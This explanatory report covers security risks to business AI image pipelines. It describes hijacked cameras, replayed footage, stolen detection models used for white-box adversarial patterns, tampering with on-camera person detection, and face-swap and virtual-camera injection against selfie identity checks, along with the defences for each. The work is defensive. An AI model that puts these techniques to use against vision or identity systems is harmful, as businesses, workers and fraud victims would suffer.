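# Cybersecurity risks to AI image processing and real-time decision systems in business

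## How an image becomes a business decision, and who would interfere

AI image processing means running a trained model on a picture to produce output a computer can act on, such as a person's position, the characters on a licence plate or a score for how alike two faces are. Businesses use it for many everyday tasks. NVIDIA's *Welcome to the DeepStream Documentation*, the chip maker's guide to its video-analysis toolkit, lists self-checkout, retail analytics, safety monitoring in hospitals and the detection of defective components in factories. Sometimes the result appears on a screen for an employee to look at, but in other systems it goes straight to another machine, which may open a gate or create an account before anyone has seen the picture. Many of these systems also work in real time, so a correct answer loses its value if it comes too late.

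Engineers call the chain from the camera or upload to the final action a pipeline. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU training text, defines cybersecurity as the protection of computer systems from deliberate interference. An attacker can interfere with an image pipeline at many points, because most stages accept whatever the previous stage passes on.

### Two example deployments

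Two invented deployments show how much these pipelines differ. At a loading dock, a fixed camera above a conveyor sends 30 frames a second to a small computer on the wall. When the software detects a person inside a marked danger zone, it signals the conveyor's controller, which stops the belt. At one metre per second, the belt moves about three centimetres between frames.

The conveyor is operational technology, the usual term for computers that control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, with counterparts in Australia, Britain, Germany and elsewhere, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) as guidance on AI in such settings. It addresses critical infrastructure rather than warehouses, but two of the risks it lists, models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes, also exist on a loading dock.

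The other deployment is an online service that opens accounts. An applicant photographs an identity document with a phone, records a short selfie video and may have an account a few minutes later. The US standards institute sets out the steps in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025):

1. Resolution: the provider collects the document and personal details, and establishes which single person the applicant claims to be.
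2. Validation: it confirms that the document and the details are genuine and accurate.
3. Verification: it confirms that the document belongs to this applicant.
4. Enrolment: it creates the account and attaches a means of logging in.

When software does all of this without an employee, NIST calls it remote unattended identity proofing. The provider then controls neither the applicant's location nor the device, so the account service controls nothing until the upload arrives. This is the main difference from the dock, whose operator owns the camera, the cable and the floor.

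### The stages of the pipeline

*MVP* (Taranco and González, 2026), which presents a design for faster vision hardware, describes how images are usually captured. A sensor converts light into a raw image, a short serial link carries it to the main chip, and an image signal processor turns it into an ordinary colour picture in memory. None of these steps checks where the light came from. A good photograph of a face produces a usable image, just as a real face does, and a dock camera that someone has nudged will keep delivering sharp pictures of the wrong piece of floor. Applicants to the account service capture images on their own phones, so the service has only the app's report as evidence that a camera took the picture.

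Transport converts frames into a compressed stream or file and delivers it to the receiving software. Network cameras commonly use RTSP, a standard protocol for video streams, and NVIDIA's toolkit accepts RTSP streams, stored files and directly attached cameras. The receiving software often treats anything from the expected address as live footage from the expected camera. An old picture of an empty floor looks the same as a current one. The toolkit includes password and certificate checks for traffic between the local computer and the cloud, but these don't cover the link between the camera and the local computer.

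Decoding turns compressed bytes back into a grid of pixels. The decoder reads dimensions, lengths and positions that the sender wrote into the file, and a flawed decoder acts on them without checking that they make sense. Decoders are conventional software, and they process the file before any AI model runs. On the account service, anyone with an internet connection can send that file.

The pipeline then resizes the image, because most models work at a set input size. A 1920 by 1080 frame reduced to 640 by 640 loses about four in five of its pixels. The pipeline may also correct the distortion of a wide-angle lens, convert the colours and group several frames into a batch. The system relies on the small image showing the same thing as the large one, but doesn't check that it does. An employee who reviews a disputed case usually opens the large image, which the model never received.

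The model stage turns pixels into numbers. The dock uses an object detector, a model that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score. The account service needs separate models to read the document's text, look for signs of forgery, compare the two faces and judge whether the selfie shows a live person. (Some businesses now give such work to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text and answers in text or calls other software.) These models return an answer for any input of the right size, including noise. Their accuracy figures hold only for pictures that resemble the ones their developers tested them on, and the models do not check for that resemblance by themselves.

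Post-processing turns the detector's raw output, a large array of numbers, into boxes through parsing and clustering, as NVIDIA explains. A detector often proposes many overlapping boxes for one person, and clustering reduces them to one. A tracker then links boxes from frame to frame, so the software can measure how long a person has stood in the zone. Both steps rely on the scene being ordinary, with a manageable number of candidate boxes and people who move smoothly instead of jumping across the picture.

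Time matters at each of these stages. When the computer cannot keep up, real-time systems commonly keep only the newest waiting frame and discard older ones, a policy that Taranco and González call "process-latest, drop-oldest". If the dock's detector needs 80 milliseconds per frame, it completes 12 or 13 of the 30 frames that arrive each second. The policy limits the delay but leaves gaps in the footage the system analyzes. High-precision detection at 30 frames a second often overloads mobile hardware in this way.

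Taranco and González also separate two delays that vendors may combine on a sales sheet. The first is the time from the start of image capture to the finished result for that frame. The second is the time until something new in the scene first appears in an output. Their own design estimates the position of known objects on every frame from their motion and runs the full detector only periodically, in the background. This cut the slowest response times by up to 66.8 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy. But motion estimates can only track objects that the detector has already found. A worker who steps into the danger zone from behind a truck is new to the scene, so whether the dock's belt stops in time depends on the second delay.

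The decision rule turns boxes and scores into an action. On the dock, it might stop the belt if a "person" box with a score of at least 0.5 overlaps the zone in two consecutive frames. The account service might approve an applicant when every score clears its limit, refuse when one falls far short, and send the rest to an employee. Such rules depend on the scores still meaning what they meant when someone chose the limits. They also tend to treat an absence of detections as safe, although a detector returns the same empty list of people when the floor is empty and when tape covers the lens.

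In the action step, the image system sends its answer to the conveyor's controller or the account database. The receiving system typically checks the message's format but not the evidence behind it. A belt that stopped for no reason starts again in a minute, but an account opened for the wrong person comes with working login credentials and stays open until somebody notices.

The system stores images, scores and outcomes, which are later used to retrain the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecMLOps*, a framework for securing machine learning in operation, that deployed models need continuous training, monitoring, testing and updating. Retraining on stored data assumes that the examples and their labels are trustworthy. If the account service labels every approved applicant as genuine, a model retrained in June will learn from a forgery approved in March as if it were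 genuine.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A confidence score usually runs from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if someone has compared the scores with real outcomes and adjusted them to match. The system turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, and treats the finding as true if the score is higher.

Any threshold leaves two kinds of error. On the dock, a false positive occurs when the system stops the belt for a pallet, and a false negative occurs when it misses a person in the zone. Raising the threshold causes fewer needless stops but more missed people, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors at once requires a better model, a better view or more evidence.

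Even a low error rate also produces many errors at video speed. Thirty frames a second add up to about 2.6 million frames a day, so a detector that wrongly reports a person in one frame out of 100,000 would stop the belt about 26 times a day if every report counted. For this reason, rules often require a detection in two or more frames in a row. Each extra frame adds 33 milliseconds of delay and filters out fewer errors than it would if errors in neighbouring frames were independent. They seldom are, since a jacket on a hook that resembles a person in one frame also resembles one in the next.

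The right balance depends on the consequences of each error. The dock's operator should accept many needless stops to avoid one injury. For the account service, a false acceptance brings fraud and a false rejection turns away a paying customer, and sensible firms will weigh these differently.

### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists classify the damage by which of three properties it affects: integrity (outputs are correct), availability (outputs arrive in time), and confidentiality (data and models stay secret).

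The standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system fail at its purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants. A person whose patterned clothing keeps the dock's detector from reporting anyone has violated its integrity. An availability attack disrupts timely and reliable access to the system. Flooding the dock's network until each answer comes two seconds late is an availability attack, even if every answer is right. An outsider breaches confidentiality by copying the account service's stored passport photographs, or by sending the service enough test images to build a working imitation of its model. Vassilev and colleagues classify both as "privacy" attacks, the usual term in their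 field.

One act can cause more than one kind of damage. Stealing passport photographs breaches confidentiality at the firm that held them, and attackers can then use the photographs in an integrity attack on another firm.

### What attackers know and can reach

"Secure" means little without saying against whom. A threat model answers that: it states what an attacker wants, knows, can touch and can spend.

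Attackers are commonly divided into two types by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals. If the dock runs a free detector that anyone can download, a thief can install the same one at home and practise until he finds an attack that works. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the results, like an applicant who uploads a document and learns whether the service approved it. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and call everything between the two types "gray-box". By that standard the thief may be a gray-box attacker, though this makes little practical difference to him. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these use only the interfaces open to normal users, and see white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

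Attackers' access varies separately from their knowledge. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) distinguishes physical access to the scene or the sensor, remote access to signals and data, and privileged access to stored data, models and settings. The paper is about cars, but its ranking carries over fairly well to business systems. Fooling the camera can take little more than a line of sight and a printed pattern, while corrupting the training data or the model generally takes privileged access. Copying a model through repeated remote queries needs neither physical nor privileged access, which makes it easier to do at scale, although success depends on how much the system's answers reveal. The contractor who maintains the dock's camera can change much more than a visitor, who can change only what the camera sees.

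### Who would interfere, and why

Fraudsters want the system to approve forged images. Their natural target is the account service, where a successful forgery gives them an account to borrow against or move stolen money through, and they can work from another country. They attack the integrity of the system's decisions and need the service to stay up.

A thief who takes goods from the dock at night benefits if the cameras report no person, and it makes little difference to him whether the detector was fooled, slow or switched off. He has to be there in person, which limits how often he can try and makes the consequences of failure more serious.

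A competitor may want a company's model, which can be built from years of labelled images, or may want the company's product to fail. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a competitor who tampers with the software libraries that a toy company builds on.

Insiders need no clever technique because they already have access. The same text describes a resentful former employee who leaks data using a login that still works. On the dock, the more likely insider is a shift worker with no grudge. He is under pressure to load trucks and tired of the belt stopping for no reason, so he tilts the camera up a few degrees. He means no harm, but he has disabled a safety system because of false positives that had seemed only a nuisance.

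Activists want attention or disruption. They may object to face recognition itself, in which case they gain more from showing publicly that the system fails than from defeating it unnoticed. Gupta and Passerone also list hacktivism, alongside insider attacks, among the origins of data theft.

Some criminals break into network cameras and video recorders to use them as computers, and have no interest in the pictures. These devices are permanently connected and often unmaintained, and an intruder can use them to attack other targets or to get into the company's network. The intruder's programs may also take up processing time that the video software needs, which accidentally impairs the dock's safety function. A threat model that covers only people who want to fool the detector omits these criminals.

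For a few businesses, the possible attackers include states. The EU text's example is face recognition at a border, which a foreign state might want to discredit or get its own people past. States are less of a concern for most warehouses.

### Attacks and ordinary errors

Image systems also fail without an attacker. Fog, glare and a dirty lens make a detector miss people, and a model becomes less accurate as the scene changes from the one it was trained on. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such errors from their taxonomy, which covers only deliberate interference. Gupta and Passerone likewise treat weather as a condition rather than an attack, but say it can amplify or hide an attack.

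The distinction matters to whoever has to estimate the risk, because an attacker repeats what works, though it makes no practical difference to the person on the conveyor. Suppose the account service wrongly accepts one crude forgery in a hundred, and that each attempt is independent. A program that submits 300 forgeries has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. After that the odds no longer apply, because the attacker reuses the forgery that passed. NIST designed the lowest of its three identity assurance levels partly to limit "highly scalable attacks", and gives automated enrolment as an example.

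Physical attacks spread in a similar way. Gupta and Passerone note that attackers can use cheap artefacts to repeat an attack across many vehicles or locations, and that an extracted model stays useful against every deployment that shares it. A pattern that hides a person at one dock may well work at every dock with the same detector and a similar camera angle.

An error rate measured on ordinary images is a poor guide to an attacker's chances, because an attacker looks for an image the system gets wrong and chooses when to show it. Investigators cannot always distinguish an ordinary error from an attack using a single log entry. Fog and a patterned jacket worn to fool the detector can both leave a frame with a person in it and no box around them. It is more useful to check whether the same miss recurs with the same jacket, the same document photograph or at the same hour of the night.

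## Compromised cameras, recorders and video streams

A modern security camera is a small computer. It usually runs a version of Linux or Android, has its own login page and may run an object detector on board. A recorder is another computer, which stores the streams from several cameras, and larger sites add management software on a Windows machine so that staff can search the footage. An intruder who controls any of these may be able to watch the premises, blind the camera, replace its footage, change the output of its model, copy that model or move into the company's network. Criminals and spies have done some of these things in real attacks. The evidence for the others comes from researchers' work on test cameras or from how the equipment works.

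### How intruders get in

Between 17 June and 22 July 2026, an unidentified operator took over 14,530 devices made by Dahua, a Chinese camera manufacturer, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. The figure comes from the attacker's own files. According to Xakep's *Хакеры взломали 14 500 камер Dahua всего за 35 дней* (2026), the operator of the campaign, known as CameraSwarm, left a working directory open on a web server, where researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found source code, logs and camera snapshots. The attacker got into 12,324 of the devices, about 85 per cent, through credential attacks, mainly password guessing, according to SC Media's *Operation CameraSwarm compromises over 14,500 Dahua devices*. Another 1,923 had flaws from 2021 that let an attacker skip the login.

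The remaining 283 sat behind routers and had no public internet address. Dahua runs a relay service that lets owners view their cameras remotely, and the operator used the devices' serial numbers to open channels to them through it. Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* reports a warning from CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, that attackers can guess the serial numbers because they follow a predictable pattern. Strangers may therefore be able to reach a business's cameras even if it has never opened its router to the internet, although they may still need a password or a flaw to get into them.

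The SANS Internet Storm Center, which analyses internet attacks, describes an automated attack that logged in with a default username and password and ran ten commands, all within two seconds. The attacking address belonged to a digital video recorder, which someone had presumably taken over in much the same way.

Old flaws also remain useful to attackers for years. In September 2021 Hikvision, another Chinese manufacturer, issued an advisory about a flaw that lets anyone who can reach an affected camera run commands on it without logging in. According to the security firm Rapid7, these commands run with the highest privileges on the device. Hikvision released a fix the same month. MyBroadband's *Critical security vulnerability affects thousands of Hikvision cameras in South Africa* reports that researchers at CYFIRMA later sampled 285,000 cameras and found that about 80,000 still lacked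 the fix.

Attackers were still trying this flaw in 2026. The security firm GreyNoise runs decoy machines on the internet and records attacks on them. Its *Spike in Attacks Targeting Digital Video Recorders in Ukraine* (2026) describes a surge from 23 September to 1 October, after months with almost no attempts against Ukraine. Nearly all of the surge came from four addresses. Three were exits of a commercial VPN service, and GreyNoise attributes their activity to a single party. The fourth was a Ukrainian address with only a possible link to the others. GreyNoise recorded no attempts from these four addresses on its decoys outside Ukraine, although attempts from other addresses rose worldwide.

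Every recorded request from the four was the same command test and carried nothing to install. An attacker would use such a test to find vulnerable devices. GreyNoise could not say whether the surge was connected with the Russian missile and drone strikes of those weeks. Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign* adds that the researchers cannot confirm that any camera was compromised. Decoys cannot establish this because they record what the attackers sent, not how real recorders elsewhere responded.

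Counts of exposed cameras need to be read with similar care. The Hacker News' *Russian Intelligence Hacks IP Cameras to Spy on Military Logistics* (2026) gives figures from Censys, a firm that scans the internet. Censys found 45,386 cameras in the Netherlands that anyone could reach online. It flagged 1,992 of them for running a service with a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited. That number falls to 541 if only flaws in the camera software itself are counted. The Dutch intelligence services had detected only a small number of break-ins, all on military supply routes.

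### What an intruder can do to the picture

Surveillance is the best-documented use of a hijacked camera. *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras*, published by Hunt.io, describes a server on which an operator kept a catalogue of 58 compromised cameras and a log of live viewing sessions, with the length and frame rate of each. The Dutch services say that Russian operators run image-recognition software over hijacked feeds to find military vehicles. A thief could use the dock's camera to learn when the night shift leaves, and could work out what the detector notices by watching the belt stop and start.

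Attackers can reach some cameras without breaking in. Flock, a US company that sells licence-plate cameras to police departments, also makes the Condor, a camera that follows people. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* found live video and administrator panels for at least 60 Condor cameras on the open internet. Anyone could watch the live video, download 30 days of recordings and change the settings without a password.

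An intruder can blind a camera simply by changing its settings. They can turn a motorised camera towards a wall, lower the resolution until people are too small to detect, or place a privacy mask (a blanked-out area meant for a neighbour's window) over the danger zone. CERT-UA has recorded cases in which intruders changed settings on Dahua devices and added accounts, though it is unclear what the changes were for. In an earlier case from Kyiv, described in IPVM's *Russian Military Used Hacked Cameras in Missile Strike on Capital, Alleges Ukraine*, the owner of a hacked camera saw it move on its own but was not concerned. He later found its footage of an air-defence battery on Telegram. Those intruders wanted a better view, but the same control could be used to point a camera away from a door.

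Replay is harder to notice because the picture looks normal. The intruder records the empty dock for an hour and later feeds that recording to the detector in place of the live stream. The intruder can do this on the camera or the recorder, or from another machine on the same network if the receiving software accepts any stream that appears to come from the camera's address. The detector then reports that the dock is empty even when someone is there. Applicants for online accounts can do something similar to identity checks by using virtual cameras on their own phones. CERT-UA's description of the Dahua cases mentions viewing, changed settings and new accounts, but not replaced footage. For most businesses, replay is a feasible attack, but there is little public evidence that it has been used.

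An intruder can also change what a camera's on-board model reports without altering the video. In 2024, the AI security company HiddenLayer examined this risk in *AI'll Be Watching You*, a study of the Wyze Cam, an inexpensive home camera that detects people on its own chip. The researchers found vulnerabilities that gave them full control of the camera, uploaded malicious packages through QR codes and attacked the person-detection model. They presented the work at the DEF CON hacker conference.

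Someone with full control of the device could replace the model file, raise the threshold until almost nothing counts as a person, or delete each "person" message before it is sent. A guard watching the screen would still see the intruder, but an operator relying on alerts would get none. The researchers studied a consumer product, and their results don't show that criminals have done this or that industrial cameras have the same flaws.

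How AI processing is split between the camera and the cloud also affects how much damage an intruder can do. Schulz, who described the Wyze research to SC Media, said local processing protects privacy but consumer devices seldom have the computing power for robust AI. He said webcam makers typically ship basic AI functions and sell better ones as a cloud service. If the basic model on the camera determines which clips are uploaded, an intruder who suppresses its detections also keeps those clips from reaching the stronger model.

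### From the video system into the company network

In November 2026, intruders used video software from GeoVision, a Taiwanese surveillance company, mainly to reach its customers' computers. Help Net Security's *Unpatched GeoVision camera software gave cryptojackers a side door into 13 organizations* (2026) reports on an investigation by Huntress, a firm that monitors business networks for intrusions. Most of the break-ins happened between 8 and 10 November.

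Each intrusion began with a GeoVision service on a Windows machine. The attackers ran scripts that checked whether Microsoft's antivirus program was active, and downloaded a driver that other criminals had used to tamper with antivirus programs. They then changed a Windows setting so that trying to start any of three security processes would open a harmless program instead. Finally, they installed a loader that fetched cryptocurrency-mining software, and on some machines they set the loader to run every 15 minutes.

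Huntress has not confirmed how the attackers got in, but they most likely exploited a known flaw. The machines Huntress sampled ran a software version built in April 2024. GeoVision had published an advisory about seven months earlier, in April 2026, on three flaws that let outsiders run code on that version without logging in. Huntress could not determine which of the three the attackers used, or whether GeoVision still supported these installations.

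The loader could also have delivered other programs, but Huntress saw no evidence that the attackers sold their access or used it for anything except mining. Neither Help Net Security nor TechRadar's *Hackers are using security cameras to break into corporate networks* mentions any tampering with video. Mining could still delay the belt's stop signal if the dock's detector ran on the same server.

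Huntress traced several break-ins in September and October to another camera management program. Help Net Security's *Compromised camera management software gives attackers a way into corporate networks* (2026) says the investigators could not confidently identify the product and found no logs from it to show how the attackers had compromised it. They did find a reverse shell, a program that connects out to the attacker and accepts commands. A company that doesn't list its camera software among its business systems may also struggle to work out how an intruder got in.

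### What a stolen camera contains

Cameras on poles and walls are also easy to steal. In September 2026 a group called stegan0gram took down a working Flock camera and copied its storage. Lee (2026) concludes that the camera was very likely at a site near Milwaukee in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*. Cox (2026) reported the theft for 404 Media in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, part of a joint investigation with WIRED.

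Flock had said that encryption protected the data on its cameras. Hackers who took one apart found two unencrypted sections of storage, one of which contained a key that unlocked videos and images of passing vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*. Over about 21 days, the camera had photographed some 50,200 vehicles and produced close to 1.6 million images, or about 32 per vehicle. These totals come from the camera's logs, and the hackers may have recovered far fewer pictures.

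The copied storage also held the camera's detection models. WIRED ran them on test footage, and they detected a person in a selfie. The camera's own results were less reliable, and the plate detector once mistook an American flag patch on a motorcycle for a plate. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) adds that the logs contained about 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images to a full disk. Deliberate interference would be hard to spot in a system that already loses images this often.

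The group stole data from one camera but did not break into Flock's cloud service. According to Jalopnik's *Hackers Figured Out How Flock Camera Systems Actually Work*, the camera seems to find and crop possible plates, while Flock's servers probably read the characters. The group therefore obtained the detectors but apparently not the plate-reading model.

Flock says its system has never had a real breach, according to Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?*. The article also describes an apparent offer of Flock access on a Russian-language forum, but the advertisement doesn't prove that the access works. Lee also found hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys written into the software. If a manufacturer uses the same credentials in every unit, they can be a more serious problem than the loss of one camera's pictures.

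### Why a copied model helps an attacker

A black-box attacker learns slowly. To test a jacket pattern against the dock's detector, the thief has to walk into the danger zone and see whether the belt stops. Each attempt requires a visit and risks discovery, and it only tells him whether the pattern worked, not how close it came.

An attacker with a copy of the model is commonly called a white-box attacker. He can run thousands of tests at home without anyone noticing. He also sees the scores, so he knows that a pattern that lowers the "person" score from 0.90 to 0.55 is better than one that lowers it to 0.80, even though the belt would still stop in both cases. Because he has the model's internal numbers, he can calculate which way to change each pixel to lower the score further. Many of the patterns that researchers use to mislead vision models are based on this calculation. The camera's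 storage may also hold the input size, the resizing code and the threshold, which would let him reproduce the other stages of the pipeline.

Because all units of a product usually run the same model, one stolen camera can weaken every other customer's security until the manufacturer replaces that model. Some models must be converted before they run on an ordinary computer, which delays an attacker, but the Flock detectors worked outside the camera in WIRED's test. The theft gives an attacker little advantage if the business uses a free public detector unchanged.

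### Controls and what each one stops

Network separation is the most effective defense against intruders who come through the internet, though it does not stop a thief who can physically reach a camera. The cameras sit on a separate network and can reach the recorder and little else, while staff connect from outside through a VPN. Scanners then cannot find the login page, and an intruder who takes over a camera cannot easily reach other systems, such as the payroll server. An FBI notice about vulnerable cameras and recorders recommends limiting their use or isolating them from the rest of the network. Huntress advises GeoVision's customers to remove unnecessary public access or restrict it to trusted addresses. The network's rules must also cover outgoing connections, because a manufacturer's relay service can bypass a router that blocks all incoming ones.

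Patching closes known flaws such as the ones in Hikvision and GeoVision products. Someone needs to be responsible for it, since cameras often belong to a facilities department that doesn't read security advisories. The business also needs to set a date by which it replaces or isolates any device that no longer gets updates, because attackers have exploited GeoVision devices that were past end of life. A patch will not remove an intruder who is already inside. In CameraSwarm, the tool that exploited the login flaws created a hidden account, and Xakep reports that on most firmware this account can survive a password change and even a factory reset. A business that finds such an account may have to reinstall the firmware or replace the device.

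A strong, different password on each device would have stopped most of the CameraSwarm break-ins. Passwords do not help where a flaw lets attackers bypass the login, and owners cannot change credentials that the manufacturer has written into the software. Accounts that manage many cameras should require a second login step, such as a code from a phone. Three per cent of Flock's police customers had declined this step, and Flock made it compulsory only in August 2026.

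Video streams need their own protection. ASIS International's *Campaign Hacking IP Cameras* reports that attackers requested video from cameras using publicly documented default passwords, and that a successful request returned a snapshot. Replacing the default with a strong password on the stream stops this, and encryption stops someone on the network from reading the video. Neither measure necessarily confirms that the video reaching the recorder comes from the right camera. To prevent another machine on the network from substituting old footage, each camera needs its own digital certificate, which the recorder checks, and the connection must reject altered data. These checks do not help once an intruder controls the camera, because the intruder can then send false footage over a valid connection.

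Two further controls protect the device, and the buyer depends on the manufacturer for both. With secure boot, a camera checks a digital signature on its software every time it starts and refuses altered versions. This stops an intruder from permanently replacing the firmware, and the model too if the signature covers the model file, but not from exploiting a flaw while the camera is running. Encrypted storage protects the pictures and models on a stolen camera if the key is in a protected chip rather than on the same disk. Flock's camera failed on this point. Even good encryption gives little protection against someone who has taken over a running camera, because the camera must decrypt the model to use it.

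Finally, the receiving software can check that the picture is live. Sensor noise makes raw frames of an empty floor differ slightly, so a long run of identical frames suggests a fault or a frozen feed. Compression can smooth out these differences in a still scene, so the operator should use the site's own night-time footage to decide how many identical frames trigger an alert. A ten-minute loop passes this test because its neighbouring frames differ. Software can look for loops by storing a short fingerprint of each frame and searching for repeated sequences. However, exact fingerprints no longer match if the intruder recompresses the footage, and looser ones cause false alarms on a floor that looks the same every night.

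A small lamp in the camera's view is harder to get around. The monitoring software blinks it in a random pattern and checks that the same pattern appears in the video. Old footage, a frozen feed, a covered lens or a camera turned away will all fail this check. An intruder with enough control could add the right pattern to old footage, but would have to do so in real time. The lamp check cannot detect a camera that sends genuine video but false detections. To catch that, someone has to move a test dummy through the danger zone from time to time and see whether the belt stops.

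## Forged images in identity checks, claims and refunds

A blinking lamp helps only a business that controls the camera. The account service doesn't control it. Neither does an insurer that receives a photo of a cracked windscreen or a shop that refunds a broken vase based on a picture, because the person who wants the money controls the scene, the camera and the file.

### Two ways past a selfie check

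A presentation attack shows a real camera something fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a screen. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds fake images into the software as if the camera had just captured them. The type of attack determines which of the account service's checks a fraudster has to beat.

Suppose a fraudster has a stolen passport and wants to open an account in its owner's name. The passport is genuine, so it passes the forgery check. He finds a video of the owner on social media, plays it on a tablet and holds the tablet up to his phone's camera. The face comparison also succeeds because the face is the owner's. The liveness test then checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. It can detect the tablet from glare on the glass, the edge of the device and a face that stays flat when the phone moves. Carta (2025), editor of the European specification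 on injection attacks, says in the talk *Injection attack* that the best liveness systems now detect screens easily.

To avoid filming a screen, the fraudster installs a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as an ordinary camera but that plays any video he chooses. The picture now has no glare or tablet edge, and it loses little or no quality on the way to the test. The liveness test can examine only the face. If the video is a real recording of the passport's owner, the test correctly finds a live person but doesn't detect where the video came from. Better screen detection gives fraudsters one more reason to switch to injection, which Carta describes as the fraudsters' solution to this problem.

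Many liveness tests also ask the applicant to turn their head or blink at an unpredictable moment. An old recording cannot follow such instructions, but a fraudster using a live face swap can. He makes the requested movements in front of a real camera, software replaces his face with the victim's, and the virtual camera passes the result to the app.

| What the fraudster does | Liveness test | Face comparison | Check on the video's source |
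|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a photo or screen up to the phone | Has to beat it | Passes if the likeness is good | Passes, because the camera is real |
| Injects a recording of the victim | Passes unless the test asks for a random action | Passes | Has to beat it |
| Injects a live face swap | Has to keep up with the prompts and hide the joins | Depends on the quality of the swap | Has to beat it |
| Puts his own photo on the victim's document and takes the selfie himself | Passes, because he is alive | Passes, because the faces match | Passes |

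In the last row, the attacker faces only the document check, which he can also attack by presentation or injection. He can print a forged card and photograph it (presentation), or send an edited image that was never printed (injection).

Carta separates the method of an injection attack (how the false video gets in) from the instrument (what the video shows). Methods include virtual cameras, phone emulators, video capture hardware, and software that replaces the pictures after a real camera has taken them. The instrument may be a stolen recording, an altered one or a wholly synthetic face. A business needs defences against both, because a deepfake detector will find nothing synthetic in a stolen recording, and a virtual-camera check doesn't examine the face.

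### What the available tools can do

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviews 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools that researchers collected from darknet forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. In the attack it describes, a fraudster starts with a stolen or forged document, makes face-swapped media to match, and feeds it into the live check through an injection tool. The fraudster also varies devices and internet addresses so that the service doesn't link the applications.

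Most of the face-swapping tools were made for entertainment. Five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could send the result to a virtual camera or equivalent. Six preserved fine facial movements. The researchers took these findings from the tools' documentation and did not test the claims, so the true numbers may be lower.

Four of the eight injection tools intercept an app's request for the camera and return false video. They commonly need a rooted or jailbroken phone, meaning one whose user has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Three install a driver that appears to every program on the device as a normal camera, which is harder to detect. The eighth combines a virtual environment with overlays or copied video streams. Some are free, and the most expensive costs about $3,000.

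Most of the tools struggled to stay in sync with random prompts. They sometimes got past checks that ran in a web browser but generally failed against newer verification apps with integrity checks. This is fairly reassuring about the typical tool of early 2025, but less so about the few that combine live face swapping with a reliable way to inject the video into the check. The World Economic Forum expects face swaps to become more realistic and injection attacks to increase.

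### Two error rates

Two measures describe how well a check separates attacks from genuine users. APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of genuine users that it rejects. If a check accepts 20 of 1,000 attacks and rejects 50 of 1,000 genuine users, its APCER is 2 per cent and its BPCER is 5 per cent.

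APCER and BPCER are meaningful only together, because a check that refuses everybody has an APCER of zero. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so both figures have to come from the same setting. An APCER also applies only to the attacks in the test, so a perfect result against paper masks is no evidence that the check can detect virtual cameras.

*Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built by employees of Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan. The detector tests the camera and ignores the picture. During a browser session, it requests a series of unusual frame heights and frame rates and records what the browser reports, what the camera delivers and how long each change takes. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual camera makes the change in software, often faster.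 Some virtual cameras also report a change that never happened.

In one example, a real camera on a Linux computer produced a frame 1,001 pixels high when requested, while a session with OBS Studio, a popular streaming program, stayed at 360 pixels and responded much faster. No single sign works on every device, so the researchers trained models on the combined measurements. They used two decision-tree methods, CatBoost and histogram gradient boosting, and a third model that combined the two.

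The data came from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The researchers used 60 per cent of it for training, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. All three models reached an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random genuine session as more genuine than a random attack, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The system's error rates are less impressive than its score of above 0.9. With the threshold set to let through 10 per cent of attacks (an APCER of 10 per cent), it rejected 14.6 per cent of genuine users. It rejected 68.3 per cent at an APCER of 1 per cent and 91.7 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The last figure is imprecise because a fifth of 2,812 attacks is about 560, and 0.1 per cent of that is roughly half an attack.

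The mix of devices may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Windows computers account for about 42 per cent of the attack sessions but only about 7 per cent of the genuine ones, so a model might partly learn to recognise desktop computers. However, Kurmankhojayev and colleagues report that training on more data noticeably improved performance. They propose using the detector at a lenient setting as one layer among several, with later checks to catch what it misses. That is sensible if a suspicious result leads to another check, but the service would lose many honest customers if it refused applications outright on that result.

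Checking the camera's name cannot replace the measurements, because the name was missing, disguised or otherwise failed to identify the program in 2,078 of the attack sessions. The method does not cover attacks that replace the video without using a virtual camera. An attacker could also, in theory, falsify the measurements. The researchers think this would probably take more effort than it is worth, but it might be worthwhile for a gang that opens thousands of accounts.

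### How much identity fraud there is

*Weaponized AI* (2026), by the security firm Group-IB, reports that the firm's fraud team helped a financial institution identify 8,065 attempts to use AI-generated photos to pass the identity check for loan applications. The team found 5,702 fraudulent accounts and 88 devices, all but five of them running Android. That is an average of about 92 attempts per phone or emulator.

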